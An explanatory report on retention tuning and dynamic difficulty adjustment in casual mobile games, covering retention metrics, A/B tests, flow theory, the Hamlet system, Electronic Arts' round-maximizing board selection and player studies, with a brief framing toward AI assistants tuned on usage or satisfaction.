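# Difficulty and retention tuning in casual games, and what it suggests for AI assistants tuned on satisfaction or usage

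## How casual games earn money and what studios count

Retention tuning means adjusting a game's difficulty, rewards and waiting times so that more players come back. It is common among studios that make casual games, which are simple, played in short sittings and mostly made for phones. Many are free-to-play, meaning they cost nothing to start and earn money from optional purchases and advertising. Mobile games earned 55% of total games revenue in 2025 and had nearly three billion players, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile accounts for 55% of total games revenue in 2025* (2026).

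Studios judge a change to a casual game mostly by whether players return and spend. AI companies face a similar choice about what to count, since they can tune an assistant on users' ratings of its answers or on how much people use it. Game studios have been doing this kind of tuning for longer, with mixed results.

### One session of a match-three game

In a match-three game, such as Candy Crush Saga, the player lines up three or more pieces of one colour to clear them from a board. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, describe the rules of one such game without naming it. Players take the levels in a fixed order and must clear each one to reach the next. To clear a level, they must meet a goal, such as a certain score, within a set number of moves or a set time.

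A round, or one attempt at a level, lasted about two minutes on average, and players won 39% of the 79 million rounds in the data. The sample includes only people who had at some point slowed to fewer than 20 rounds a week, so keener players may win more often. Some levels take two or three tries and others take 20 or more.

A player loses a life for each failed round. They can hold up to five lives, and lost lives come back one at a time, every 30 minutes. At a 39% win rate, five lives last about eight rounds, or a little over 15 minutes, and a full refill then takes two and a half hours. Players can skip the wait by buying a life with coins, the game's own currency. Everyone starts with 70 coins and can buy more with real money. Players can also spend coins on boosters, which make a level easier, for example by reducing the number of colours on the board.

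After level 40, and again after every 20 levels, a gate locks the higher levels for five days unless the player spends about a dollar's worth of coins to open it. Players can still play earlier levels while waiting. They also have to watch 10- to 30-second video ads before starting another round.

### Why revenue depends on players coming back

Few players ever pay. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (Burelli, 2022) puts the normal share of buyers at well below 10%. In the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, more than 99% of the players who quit within 28 days had spent nothing. Of those who played longer, 4.1% had spent money in the first 28 days. Staying does not by itself turn people into customers, since those who like a game are more likely both to stay and to pay, and later levels are harder. Players can also get very far without paying. According to Mobilegamer.biz's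 *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, staff of King, the game's maker, told a developers' conference that millions of players had passed level 10,000 and that most of them had never paid.

Paying players often make repeated purchases, and some games depend heavily on a few of them for revenue. *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (Zendle, Flick, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) analysed $4.7 billion of purchases across 2,873 mobile games. In some games all spenders spent roughly the same amount, but in the group of games where spending was most concentrated, 1% of spenders supplied about 38% of the revenue.

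Players take time to make a first purchase as well as repeat ones. Kristensen (2022) observes in *Operationalising Difficulty in Puzzle Games*, a dissertation written with the studio Tactile Games, that users of free-to-play games must spend time in a game and become invested in it before the offers work. Xavier Guardiola, King's senior director of data science, likened retained players to compound interest, because someone who stays today may start spending many levels later.

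Players who never pay still bring in money if a game carries advertising, because each extra round is a chance to show another advertisement. Some match-three games have carried no advertisements. King removed them from its games in 2013 and earned money only from purchases through 2017, according to Harvard's *Data is King*.

The two sources of income can favor different levels of difficulty. Korbut, a producer at a studio that relies on both, explains in *How SayGames uses game analytics to balance difficulty in hybrid puzzle games* that advertising rewards long play, whereas players who find a game too easy may never need a booster. The conflict also appears at gates, where Ascarza and colleagues found that spending peaked but players were more likely to quit than at other levels.

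### The main measurements

Studios follow all this through a few standard quantities. The examples in the table use invented figures.

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retention on day N | Players who play on the Nth day after installing ÷ all players who installed | 1,000 people install and 400 play the next day: day-1 retention is 40% |
| Churn rate | Players who then go a set period without playing ÷ all players in the group | 1,000 people clear level 40 and 150 of them do not play for the next 30 days: churn is 15% |
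| Daily active users | Number of people who play on a given day, usually as an average over a period | 200, 250 and 300 people play on three successive days: the average is 250 |
| Monthly active users | Number of people who play at least once in a calendar month | One person plays on 20 days and another on one day: there are two monthly users |
| Session length | Total playing time ÷ number of sessions | 60 minutes over 12 sessions: 5 minutes |
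| Lifetime value | Sum, over all days since installing, of retention on that day × average revenue per active player that day | 5 days of play on average, at $0.10 a day: $0.50 |

Retention falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Ascarza and colleagues studied a random sample of 10,000 players of the match-three game, whose owner also ran an experiment with easier levels. They report that 47.54% of the sample played on the day after installing and 9.02% played on day 28.

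That is a strong result by industry standards. *Mobile retention benchmarks 2026* (Iljuk, 2026) summarizes data from the analytics company GameAnalytics. The median game kept about 22% of players on day 1, 4% on day 7 and 0.7% on day 30. The top tenth of games reached about 40%, 12% and 4%. Small and early-stage studios use GameAnalytics heavily, which probably lowers the medians.

These percentages count only people who played on that exact day, which is the definition in GameAnalytics' *Smarter A/B testing*. Someone who plays on days 27 and 29 but not on day 28 isn't counted in the day-28 figure.

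Churn is harder to measure because nobody cancels a free game. People stop playing, and the studio has to decide how many days of inactivity count as leaving. Ascarza and colleagues use 30. With a shorter period, a studio gets its answer sooner but miscounts more pauses as departures, which is a real risk in a game whose gates make players wait five days. SayGames used to count players as lost if they entered a level and did not move on, but Korbut writes that some of them were still trying to beat the level over several sessions or even several days.

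Playtika, whose games include bingo, solitaire and simulated slot machines, averaged 7.1 million daily and 21.5 million monthly active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Playtika calls off sale search as Q3 revenue holds flat at $674m* (2026). The daily figure is a third of the monthly one, so the average monthly user played on about ten days a month. Both figures can count the same person more than once. Under the definitions in Playtika's *2025 Annual Report*, a person who plays two of its games on one day counts as two daily users.

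On an average day 333,000 of those users, or 4.7%, bought something. Revenue for the quarter was $673.8 million. Dividing that by 92 days and 7.1 million daily users gives $1.03 per user per day, up from $0.89 a year earlier. Over that year Playtika's daily audience shrank by 13% while its revenue stayed level.

Session length varies widely even among successful games. GameDev Reports' *GameAnalytics*, a summary of 2026 benchmarks, reports sessions of 8 minutes for the top 10% of mobile games and about 22 minutes for the top 1%.

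Retention affects revenue through lifetime value. Between the two published points on the match-three game's curve, retention on day N can reasonably be approximated as 0.475 divided by the square root of N. Adding those values for days 1 to 28, plus the day of installation, gives about 5.4 days of play for the average new player. If each day of play earned ten cents (an invented figure), that player would be worth 54 cents over the four weeks. If a change to the game raised retention by a tenth on every day after installation, the average would rise to 5.8 days and the value to 58 cents, or about $44,000 more over a million installations.

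Better retention also means a studio can afford to pay more for each installation it buys through advertising. Playtika describes managing this spending by how long a new user takes to pay back the cost.

### A/B tests, and what they can measure cheaply

A studio runs an A/B test to find out whether a change raises retention. It randomly assigns players to the old version or the new one and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the change caused it.

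The makers of Cookie Cats, a mobile puzzle game, used such a test to decide where to put the first gate. Some players met it at level 30 and others at level 40. The sample was 90,189 players, according to a notebook on CoCalc. *Multiple Numerical Samples*, a set of teaching materials from UC San Diego, describes gates as a way to encourage purchases and to force a break meant to increase and prolong the player's enjoyment. The comparison, however, focuses on retention.

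Retention is easy for a studio to test. With 45,000 players in each group and retention near 45%, two groups with the same true retention will differ by less than about 0.65 percentage points in 19 tests out of 20. A true difference of one point will therefore usually show up. Collecting the data takes no extra work because the studio's servers already log who plays.

Suppose the studio asked players whether they were enjoying the game, and one in a hundred answered. Each group would have 450 replies, and the margin of error for a yes-or-no question would be about ten times as wide, at 6.5 points. Players who had already quit in annoyance would be the least likely to reply, so the survey would also overstate how many players enjoyed the game.

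Studios have many small changes to test. Tactile Games typically adds around 50 levels to a single game every two weeks, according to Kristensen. GameAnalytics sells software that lets a studio run up to 100 tests at once, and the marketing scholar Julian Runge titled a 2025 publication *Gaming Companies Run Thousands of Experiments a Year*.

Studios tend to ask players directly about enjoyment at other times. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) places small tests of whether a game is fun before launch and large quantitative tests after it. King interviews players about major changes. According to GamesBeat's *Why King is leaning into qualitative data*, King drew on interviews when it introduced a new candy pattern to Candy Crush Saga in February 2025, a project that took years and more than 60,000 adjustments to levels. A studio could not interview players about every routine adjustment.

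The length of a test matters even when it measures retention. One of King's first A/B tests was on level 65 of Candy Crush Saga, which was notoriously hard. Greater difficulty raised purchases in the short term, but an easier version kept players for longer. Guardiola advised designers to be ready for long tests. Runge also warns of novelty effects, in which players respond to a change only because it is new.

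### Target and proxy

A target is what someone wants to achieve, and a proxy is the measurable quantity they optimize in its place. Studios use retention as a proxy for two targets: future revenue and a game that people enjoy. Retention is closely linked to revenue because days of play are a direct input to lifetime value. Its link to enjoyment is looser. Bored players do tend to leave, but a satisfied player who deletes the game after finishing the last level also counts as churn, and a player who opens it on day 28 only to collect a daily reward counts as retained.

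Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people start working to raise it. A studio may learn something about players' enjoyment by tracking retention. But if it ships whichever version has higher retention, and does this hundreds of times, it will also keep changes that bring players back for other reasons.

Some people in the industry doubt that enjoyment can guide design. Korbut calls "fun" and "boring" subjective judgments and trusts only test results. King's analysts try to separate fun from difficulty, using how long players take to pass a level and how long they take to abandon it. Jan Wedekind, King's head of central insights, said that fixing the 100 levels that scored lowest for fun had raised engagement significantly. The measure is still a proxy, because King infers fun from what players do.

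## Adjusting difficulty to make games more enjoyable

Dynamic difficulty adjustment means changing how hard a game is for a particular player during or between rounds, usually without telling them. Researchers took it up to make games more enjoyable, because a single fixed difficulty bores some players and frustrates others. Letting players choose easy, medium or hard only partly solves the problem. In *Colwell's Castle Defence*, Colwell and Glavin (2018) describe a mode of the shooter Overwatch that they found too easy on medium and impossible on hard, so they built a game that set its own difficulty.

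### The flow model

Most of this work rests on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of "flow", which is complete absorption in an activity that a person enjoys for its own sake. *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) lists his conditions for flow, including clear goals, immediate feedback and a sense of control. Games meet many of these conditions, and Csikszentmihalyi often used games as examples.

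The condition for flow most relevant to difficulty is a match between challenge and skill. The usual diagram plots challenge against skill. People become anxious when a task is far too hard and bored when it is far too easy. Flow lies between the two, in a diagonal band that designers call the flow channel. The band slopes upward because players improve with practice, so a game has to get harder to stay equally absorbing.

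The model implies that a given player's enjoyment rises with difficulty up to some moderate level and then falls, a pattern researchers call an inverted U. The model does not specify where the peak lies, for instance whether a player should win half of all rounds or four in five.

### From the model to a control loop

A game cannot observe boredom or anxiety directly, so designers infer them from how well someone is playing. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) explains how to build a system that adjusts difficulty this way. The developer usually picks three to five variables that reflect success or failure, such as lives lost or towers destroyed. At regular intervals, the software divides the player's performance by the performance expected at that point. A result near 1 means the difficulty is about right, and the developer might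 accept anything from 0.8 to 1.2. If the player was expected to destroy ten towers and has destroyed six, the result is 0.6 and the game becomes easier.

Sepulveda and colleagues advise even experienced designers not to guess the expected figure. They recommend testing the game on real players, asking in a survey who had fun, and using the results of those who did as the reference. The system therefore uses reported enjoyment only once, during calibration. After release, the software measures only performance, so it will make the game easier for someone who is losing but enjoying the struggle.

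A developer can also use the same loop for a different goal, as Electronic Arts did when it adjusted difficulty to increase the number of rounds people played.

### Hamlet, a system for Half-Life

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes Hamlet, an early system for adjusting difficulty during play. Hamlet ran inside the engine of Half-Life, a first-person shooter in which players search buildings, fight enemies and pick up health packs and ammunition. It was meant to detect "flailing", when a player keeps drifting toward a situation she can't get out of with her current supplies.

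They borrowed their method from inventory theory, which businesses use to decide how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain. Health is the stock in this case, and enemy attacks are the demand. Hamlet records how much damage the player takes over time and works out the mean and the spread. It then treats total future damage as the sum of many small random amounts. Such a sum approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives a simple formula for the chance that the player will run out of health within a time t:

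P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((z − μt) / (σ√t))

Here z is the player's current health, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of damage per second, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in the outer brackets.

Suppose a player has 45 points of health and loses an average of 4 points a second, with a standard deviation of 6 (the damage figures are invented). Over ten seconds, the expected damage is 40 points with a standard deviation of about 19, so the chance of running out of health is roughly 40%. A health pack worth 20 points would cut that chance to about 9%. Making the enemies less accurate instead, so that average damage falls to 3 points a second, would cut it to about 21% if the standard deviation stayed the same.

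The formula assumes that hits are independent and equally likely at any time. But fights come in bursts, and Hunicke and Chapman call the formula's result a crude indicator of need. They preferred an approximation that needed little computation because the software had to run during play on ordinary hardware.

Hamlet is designed to respond to a predicted shortfall with reactive changes, which affect enemies already attacking the player, and proactive changes, which affect enemies and supplies that have yet to appear. Reactive changes work quickly and predictably, but a player may notice that an enemy's aim has suddenly worsened. Proactive changes are easier to hide but harder to get right. If one is based on a wrong prediction about the coming fight, the system may need a reactive correction, and in the worst case the corrections accumulate and the game behaves erratically.

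The design also assigns each intervention a cost based on where the player is, how often she has died there and how many times Hamlet has already helped. The cost is meant to stop Hamlet from intervening the same way every time, which would make the game feel trivial.

Hunicke and Chapman sketch two policies. A "comfort zone" policy keeps the player at about 50% health, with occasional swings to 25% or 75%. A "discomfort zone" policy, for experienced players, makes supplies scarce and enemies accurate, so the player spends most of the time fighting back from 15% or 20% health. Both count as good play under the flow model, so a designer still has to decide what kind of experience a player should have.

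In their worked example, a player with 45% health meets four enemies and keeps dying while most of them are still alive. Hamlet might first leave a health pack in the scene, strengthen her ammunition or weaken the enemies' attacks. If she still needs a lot of help, it can put more supplies on defeated enemies or replace the next enemies with a type she has beaten before.

Hunicke and Chapman planned to test Hamlet on players wearing heart-rate monitors. They would count it a success if the adjusted game kept players alive longer and equally aroused. Neither measure is a report of enjoyment. Hunicke followed up a year later with *The case for dynamic difficulty adjustment in games* (2005). Sepulveda and colleagues cite it for the observation that adjustment can improve players' experience without sophisticated AI.

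### What players reported

Colwell and Glavin tested their castle game on 30 people. Enemies attack in waves, some going for the player and others for the castle gate. After each wave, the software averages the health of the player and the gate and sorts the player into one of five tiers. Players in the weakest tier face one extra enemy in the next wave and those in the strongest face five, whereas the ordinary version always adds three. An early version hardly helped weak players. Their gates stayed intact in the first waves even when the players took heavy damage, so the software rated them as average. Colwell and Glavin fixed this by halving the gate's weight in the average.

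Colwell and Glavin then compared the eight weakest and eight strongest players. On a ten-point scale, average enjoyment rose from 5.8 to 8 among the weak players and from 5.9 to 8.3 among the strong ones. But everyone played the ordinary version first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Colwell and Glavin reply that practice could have affected only the weak players' results, because the aim was for strong players to reach lower levels. That answers the concern about levels reached, but practice could still have made the game more fun for both groups.

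The strong players' games also became shorter. A studio judging the change by session length might therefore have dropped it, even if the reported gain in enjoyment was real.

Studies with more players or a fairer comparison have been less encouraging. Robb and Zhang (2022) tested 221 people and found that those with adjusted difficulty performed better than the others, but did not differ significantly in enjoyment or flow. Nunes, in *Modelling Player Skill in a Procedurally Generated Single-Player Videogame*, compared three versions of a shooting game with 30 players. One version adapted to skill using Elo ratings (the system used to rank chess players), one became steadily harder, and one varied in difficulty at random. Players showed no significant preference. With so few players, the study could have missed a real preference, but it would probably have detected a large advantage over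 random difficulty.

Research since 2024 has not settled whether adjusting difficulty makes games more enjoyable. In a master's thesis, *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Video Games Using Machine Learning*, Felício (2024) found that drastic automatic changes gave players a slightly less positive experience than fixed difficulty. *From Frustration to Fun* (2025) tested three ways of adapting puzzles on 18 people, who had similarly positive experiences with all three. It included no version with fixed difficulty, so it cannot show whether adapting the puzzles helped.

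In Gold and Dhou's *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting* (2026), 42 people were randomly assigned to one of two versions of a fighting game. In the adaptive version, enemies gradually favored whichever tactics had worked against the player. People rated their concentration, challenge and immersion before and after playing for a few minutes. Gold and Dhou give no scores or test results for the comparison, and suggest the session was too short for players to register the changes. They cite Ang and Mitchell's *Comparing Effects of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Systems on Video Game Experience* (2017) as part of the evidence that such effects become easier to spot once players know a game's pace.

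There is better evidence that automatic adjustment can achieve the intended difficulty. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) used eye-tracking and other bodily signals to adjust the difficulty of a virtual reality training task in real time. People's difficulty ratings clustered on "Just Right", with significantly fewer at "Too Easy" and "Too Difficult" than in an earlier experiment without real-time adjustment. The results for enjoyment may therefore be disappointing less because the adjustment fails than because the right difficulty doesn't necessarily make a game fun.

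### Does moderate difficulty give the most enjoyment?

Many studies test that assumption by asking people how well the challenge matched their skill and how much they enjoyed themselves, then looking for a correlation. But people who enjoyed a game may be more inclined to call it well balanced. In a stronger test, researchers randomly assign players to different balances of challenge and skill.

*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) tested difficulty adjustment in a two-player tactical game with 311 participants. An AI opponent searched ahead through possible moves, as a strong chess program does, but chose moves that would keep the game at a set balance between difficulty and skill. It achieved the intended balances without participants noticing, but the different balances had no significant effect on enjoyment or engagement.

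In the second experiment of *Objective Difficulty-Skill Balance Impacts Perceived Balance but Not Behaviour* (Deterding and Cutting, 2023), 309 people each played five matches of a game resembling Go against an AI that was trying to win, to draw or to lose. Participants judged the AI that tried to draw to be the most balanced opponent, as the theory predicts. But the balance did not affect how they behaved in play, and their positive experiences did not follow a consistent inverted U.

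The researchers preregistered both studies, committing to their predictions and analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. With about 100 people in each group, the studies would usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in enjoyment, but they could easily miss one half that size. Participants also played only five matches of an unfamiliar game, whereas people can play Candy Crush Saga for months, and boredom may take longer than five matches to set in.

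Much larger collections of ratings partly support the flow model. *Leveling up fun* analysed about 1.8 million votes on roughly 262,000 levels of a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. In all three, people preferred levels of intermediate difficulty. They also liked levels that were about as hard as they had expected, and a sense of achievement mattered too. Two controlled experiments confirmed the roles of expectation and achievement.

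These votes show what people liked among levels they had played, and a designer who judges difficulty well may also be good at other parts of level design. Still, the contrast with the experiments is informative, because someone who plays many levels can compare an absorbing one with a dull one, whereas each participant in Deterding and Cutting's study faced only one kind of opponent. Moderate difficulty probably makes games somewhat more enjoyable, but by less than the designers of adaptive systems assumed.

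Other things may matter as much as difficulty. Deterding and Cutting suggest novelty, a sense of progress and how players interpret what happens to them. They cite two earlier studies by Lomas and colleagues. In the first, from 2013, players stayed longer with easier versions of an educational game. An inverted U would predict this only if even the easier versions were already hard for most players. The second, "Is Difficulty Overrated?" (2017), examines choice, novelty and suspense instead.

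Suspense is difficult to separate from balance, since a close match is both well balanced and uncertain until the end. But a designer can create suspense without changing the overall chance of winning, for example by keeping the result in doubt until the last few moves. A system that adjusts only the win rate would miss this way of making a game more suspenseful.

Deterding and Cutting also found flow theory too vague to test severely, because it does not say which balance is best, for whom and by how much, so almost any result can be made to fit. *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* (Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, 2024), a review of the literature, reports mixed results for players' experience and criticizes the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory".

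### Why designers hide adjustments

Sepulveda and colleagues say the biggest challenge in changing difficulty during play is keeping players from noticing. They advise making changes while the player is dead, between scenes or in places the player has not yet seen, and leaving large changes, such as resizing a room, for a loading screen. Colwell and Glavin varied the number of enemies because people in early tests noticed changes in speed and damage.

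Hunicke and Chapman argue for hiding adjustments mainly because visible ones break the fiction. An enemy that shoots well and then badly, for no reason within the story, reminds players that they are dealing with software. Players can also exploit adjustments they know about, for example by dying on purpose because repeated deaths bring extra health packs. And a win may feel less earned if the player suspects that the game arranged it.

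Adjusting difficulty can mislead players about their own ability, even if they never find out. For *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence*, Constant and Levieux (2019) built three games testing logic, movement and perception. In each game, players bet on whether they would succeed, which showed how they rated their chances. Some players faced random difficulty, while others faced difficulty adapted to their performance. The adapted version led to high levels of overconfidence. Constant and Levieux suggest that this confidence may be part of why adjustment improves the experience, which would mean that some of the enjoyment depends on a mistaken belief.

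This matters less in a game played for amusement than in one meant to teach or train, where people may act on their beliefs about their own ability. It may also matter in a free-to-play game, if a player is deciding whether one more paid attempt will be enough.

Researchers know less about what happens when players discover an adjustment. *Leveling up fun* found that people liked levels that matched their expectations. A hidden change alters the difficulty without altering what the player expects, which is one reason to expect some disappointment. Reactions to the idea of automatic adjustment vary. When Smeddinck and colleagues interviewed 40 people who had tried both automatic and manual adjustment, nine spoke favorably of automatic adjustment in games, six were rather negative, and the others took no clear position.

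### Letting players choose

Games can also let players set the difficulty themselves, which the designer Ernest Adams argued might be better than purely automatic adjustment (*The Designer's Notebook*, Game Developer, 2008). The usual objection is that opening a menu interrupts play. Jenova Chen, another designer, tried to avoid this in his game flOw by building the choice into the world. The player steers a small sea creature that eats other organisms. Eating one special piece takes the creature down to a harder layer, and eating another takes it back up.

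In their first study, Smeddinck and colleagues had 40 participants guide a bird upward in one-minute rounds. Each participant tried three ways of setting the difficulty, in varying order: a menu with five levels, a choice of five starting boosts within the game, and automatic adjustment based on their last five rounds. On a five-point scale, the sense of autonomy averaged 3.07 with the built-in choice, 2.90 with the menu and 2.68 with automatic adjustment. Only the difference between the built-in choice and automatic adjustment was statistically significant. Enjoyment was almost identical, at 3.34 with the built-in choice, 3.38 with the menu and 3.30 with automatic adjustment.

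The menu did not make the game less immersive either, although the researchers had expected it to. A second study, in which 18 people played a version of flOw, again found less autonomy under automatic adjustment, this time compared with the menu. Samples of this size cannot rule out small differences in enjoyment, but the studies give no sign that players lose much by controlling the difficulty themselves.

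Three quarters of interviewees said they liked being able to change the settings. Half said they generally preferred games to be challenging or hard, which performance data alone would not reveal. Smeddinck and colleagues also discuss systems that combine the two approaches, in which players say whether they want the game easier or harder and the software determines the specific changes.

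## Adjusting difficulty to maximize the number of rounds played

Systems such as Hamlet step in when a player seems to be in trouble. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and three colleagues at Electronic Arts argue that this is too short-sighted. Designers may be right to make a level easier, but they do not know how easy it should be for the best long-term result. The team built a system to maximize the total number of rounds a person plays before quitting or finishing the game, and ran it in a match-three game for phones.

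They could have chosen playing time or the number of days on which someone plays, but found that many such measures rise and fall together. Rounds were also the easiest to count in their model. Counting rounds ruled out the bad solution of making every level so easy that players rush to the end, because any route through the game that includes repeated attempts scores higher than the shortest one.

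### Levels, trials and quitting

In the model, a player's state consists of the level k and the trial t, which is the number of the current attempt at that level. A player on her fourth attempt at level 30 is in state (30, 4). If she wins, she moves to (31, 1), the first trial of level 31. If she loses and tries again, she moves to (30, 5). After either result, she may instead quit for good. Xue and colleagues ignore replays of earlier levels, which are rare in most games.

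Each state has three probabilities:

- w, the chance of winning the round
- cW, the chance of quitting after a win
- cL, the chance of quitting after a loss

Xue and colleagues counted a player as having quit after seven days without play. They used earlier players' records to estimate cW and cL, the shares of winners and losers in each state who then quit. They treated these two rates as fixed and w as the quantity the studio could control.

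R(k,t) is the number of rounds a player in state (k,t) can expect to play from then on, including the one about to start:

R(k,t) = 1 + w(1 − cW) R(k+1,1) + (1 − w)(1 − cL) R(k,t+1)

The 1 counts the current round. The next term is the chance that the player wins and stays, multiplied by the rounds she can expect from the first trial of the next level. The last term does the same for a player who loses and stays. Someone who quits adds nothing more. (Xue and colleagues print R(k+1,t) for the next level, but by their own rules a win always leads to its first trial.)

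Players never return to an earlier state, so the software can work backwards from the end of the game, a method called dynamic programming. Finishing the last level is worth zero because no rounds are left to play. Xue and colleagues set a limit of 30 trials per level and assigned a value of 1 to reaching it. From these fixed values, the software finds the best w for the 29th trial of the last level, then the 28th, and so on back to the first trial of the first level.

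The system's churn rates depend only on the level and the attempt number, so an expert and a novice on the same attempt at the same level have the same recommended win rate. Xue and colleagues expected that predicting churn for each player would improve accuracy but complicate the calculation, and they left it for future work.

### Why the best choice is always an extreme

Collecting the terms that contain w gives:

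R(k,t) = 1 + (1 − cL) R(k,t+1) + w[(1 − cW) R(k+1,1) − (1 − cL) R(k,t+1)]

The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on w, so R is linear in w. The easiest board allowed gives the most rounds if the bracket is positive, and the hardest does if it is negative. A moderately difficult board never gives more rounds than both extremes, whereas in the flow model enjoyment peaks at moderate difficulty. Players may still win a moderate share of their rounds, for example if they get several hard boards followed by an easy one.

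The line is straight because cW and cL are assumed not to depend on w, so someone who loses on a nearly impossible board is no more likely to quit than someone who loses on an easy one. If very hard boards drive more people away, the line curves and a moderate board could be best.

The bracket compares the rounds expected after a win with those expected after a loss. A loss adds a round because the player has to repeat the level, but she may quit first. Suppose that players who clear the level go on to play 19 more rounds on average, counting those who quit after winning, and that the chance of quitting after a loss, cL, is the same on every trial. We calculate that the hardest boards then maximize rounds if cL is below 5%, and the easiest boards do if it is above 5%. At exactly 5%, difficulty makes no difference, because the one extra round offsets a 5% chance of losing the 20 rounds expected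 from the next trial onward.

The system should therefore make the game easier at points where losing drives many players away, and harder at points where they will tolerate losing.

### An example from the last level

The conflict between playing more rounds and making progress is clearest on the last level. In our own example calculation, finishing the game is worth zero, and 5% of players quit after a loss. The studio can choose any win rate between 0.15 and 0.75, the range that Xue and colleagues found on one level of their game. To keep the calculation short, we stop counting at the third trial, which is worth 1.

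With the hardest boards, a player on her second trial can expect 1 + 0.85 × 0.95 × 1 = 1.81 rounds. On her first trial, she can expect 1 + 0.85 × 0.95 × 1.81 = 2.46. The calculation for the easiest boards is the same, except that the chance of losing is 0.25 instead of 0.85.

| | Hardest boards (w = 0.15) | Easiest boards (w = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds from the second trial | 1.81 | 1.24 |
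| Expected rounds from the first trial | 2.46 | 1.29 |
| Chance of winning within two trials | 27% | 93% |

The hardest boards score nearly twice as well, although most players have not won on them after two tries. The gap is wider under the paper's limit of 30 trials, where the hardest boards give about 5.2 rounds and the easiest 1.3. Under that limit, 22% of players fail to finish the game on the hardest boards, compared with fewer than 2% on the easiest.

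This shows the objective but not what players experienced. Few people reach the last level of a match-three game, and studios keep adding new levels. Xue and colleagues do not report how often the system chose hard boards or how the system affected the share of rounds players won. They do mention that designers could treat repeated recommendations of an easier setting for a level as a reason to make that level easier for everyone.

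### A hundred starting boards

To control w, the studio needed to change difficulty without players noticing, because Xue and colleagues wanted to avoid making people feel "coddled or abused". Lowering a level's goal would have been simple, but a player would see the change when she tried again.

The match-three game already had a suitable way to adjust difficulty. At the start of each round, it laid out the board from one of 100 random seeds, which are numbers that determine the starting arrangement. Some arrangements put many pieces of one color close together, which makes them easier to match. On one level, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest board and 15% on the hardest, which works out to an average of 1.3 and 6.7 attempts per win. Since the starting board varied anyway, a deliberately chosen one would not have looked unusual.

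Before each round, the player's phone contacted a server, which looked up the best win rate for her level and trial and sent back a seed. The server chose the seed at random from the five best candidates so that she would not keep getting the same board.

Xue and colleagues first checked whether difficulty was related to quitting. The game had more than 200 levels. Up to level 20, the number of remaining players fell even though the levels were easy. Between levels 21 and 80, sharp increases in difficulty coincided with steep drops in players. Beyond level 80, the levels were very hard but the number of players declined slowly, perhaps because the people still playing liked a challenge. These patterns could not prove that difficulty caused people to leave, so the studio needed an experiment.

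### What the live test found

Electronic Arts began an A/B test two weeks after the game's worldwide release. The control group received random starting boards, as in the ordinary game, and the other group received boards the system selected. The studio increased the second group's share of players in three phases.

| Phase | Share with selected boards | Duration | Change in rounds played | Change in minutes played |
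|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About a month | +4.4% on iOS, +4.5% on Android | +4.4% on iOS, +4.8% on Android |
| 2 | 40% | About a month | +7.0% on iOS, +7.9% on Android | +7.9% on iOS, +9.0% on Android |
| 3 | 70% | About four months, and still running | +7.2% on iOS, +6.3% on Android | +8.0% on iOS, +7.3% on Android |

The increases in rounds were statistically significant in every phase. Xue and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the first phase to a lack of data, since their estimates of churn and win rates came partly from a trial release whose design later changed. Rounds averaged 3.3 to 3.7 minutes in both groups, so nearly all of the extra playing time came from extra rounds.

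This is good evidence that selecting the boards made people play more, but weaker evidence that the long-term calculation helped, because Xue and colleagues compared their system only with random boards. A simple rule, such as giving players an easy board after three losses, might have worked as well.

Revenue from in-game purchases did not differ significantly between the groups. Xue and colleagues had worried that maximizing play might conflict with earning money. They suggest the system had little effect on revenue because it mostly kept players who were close to quitting, who seldom spend. Ascarza and colleagues likewise found that almost nobody who quit early had spent anything. However, Xue and colleagues give no revenue figures, so the test may have missed a small gain or loss.

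They also do not report whether people enjoyed the game more. Extra rounds could have come from easier boards that kept frustrated players from leaving, or from harder boards that made patient players repeat levels. Players would probably like the easier boards but might not like the harder ones. The 330,000-player trial of easier levels in another match-three game is better evidence of what lower difficulty does by itself.

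Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, asked players about their experience. Their software uses falling playing time as a sign that a player may quit. If playing time keeps falling during repeated attempts at one challenge, the software makes the game easier, and if it keeps falling from one challenge to the next, the software makes the game harder. One hundred people tried seven prototype games, spending two weeks with each of three versions: one without adjustment, one that changed the overall skill of computer-controlled characters, and one that changed specific features such as an enemy's speed.

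The version that changed specific features had the highest average playing time and questionnaire scores in all seven games, so people can play more and also report a better experience. But the questionnaire measured absorption, flow and similar states, which are not the same as enjoyment. The participants had also agreed to a six-week study, and may have kept playing when ordinary players would have deleted the game.

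### Patents and the company's statement

Electronic Arts applied for a patent on adjusting difficulty in March 2016, and four of the paper's five authors are among its inventors. The patent, *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), describes software that predicts how likely a user is to stop playing and changes a "knob", meaning any variable that alters the game. The knob might be a random seed, an enemy's health or the accuracy of a character's throw. In some versions, the adjustment is "undetectable by a user". For example, if the game displays an enemy's health as a number, the software can change something less visible instead.

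The inventors contrast this with racing games that speed up a player's car when she falls behind. Players often notice such help, and it can drive them away. The patent also lets a studio turn adjustment off in some situations, such as tournaments.

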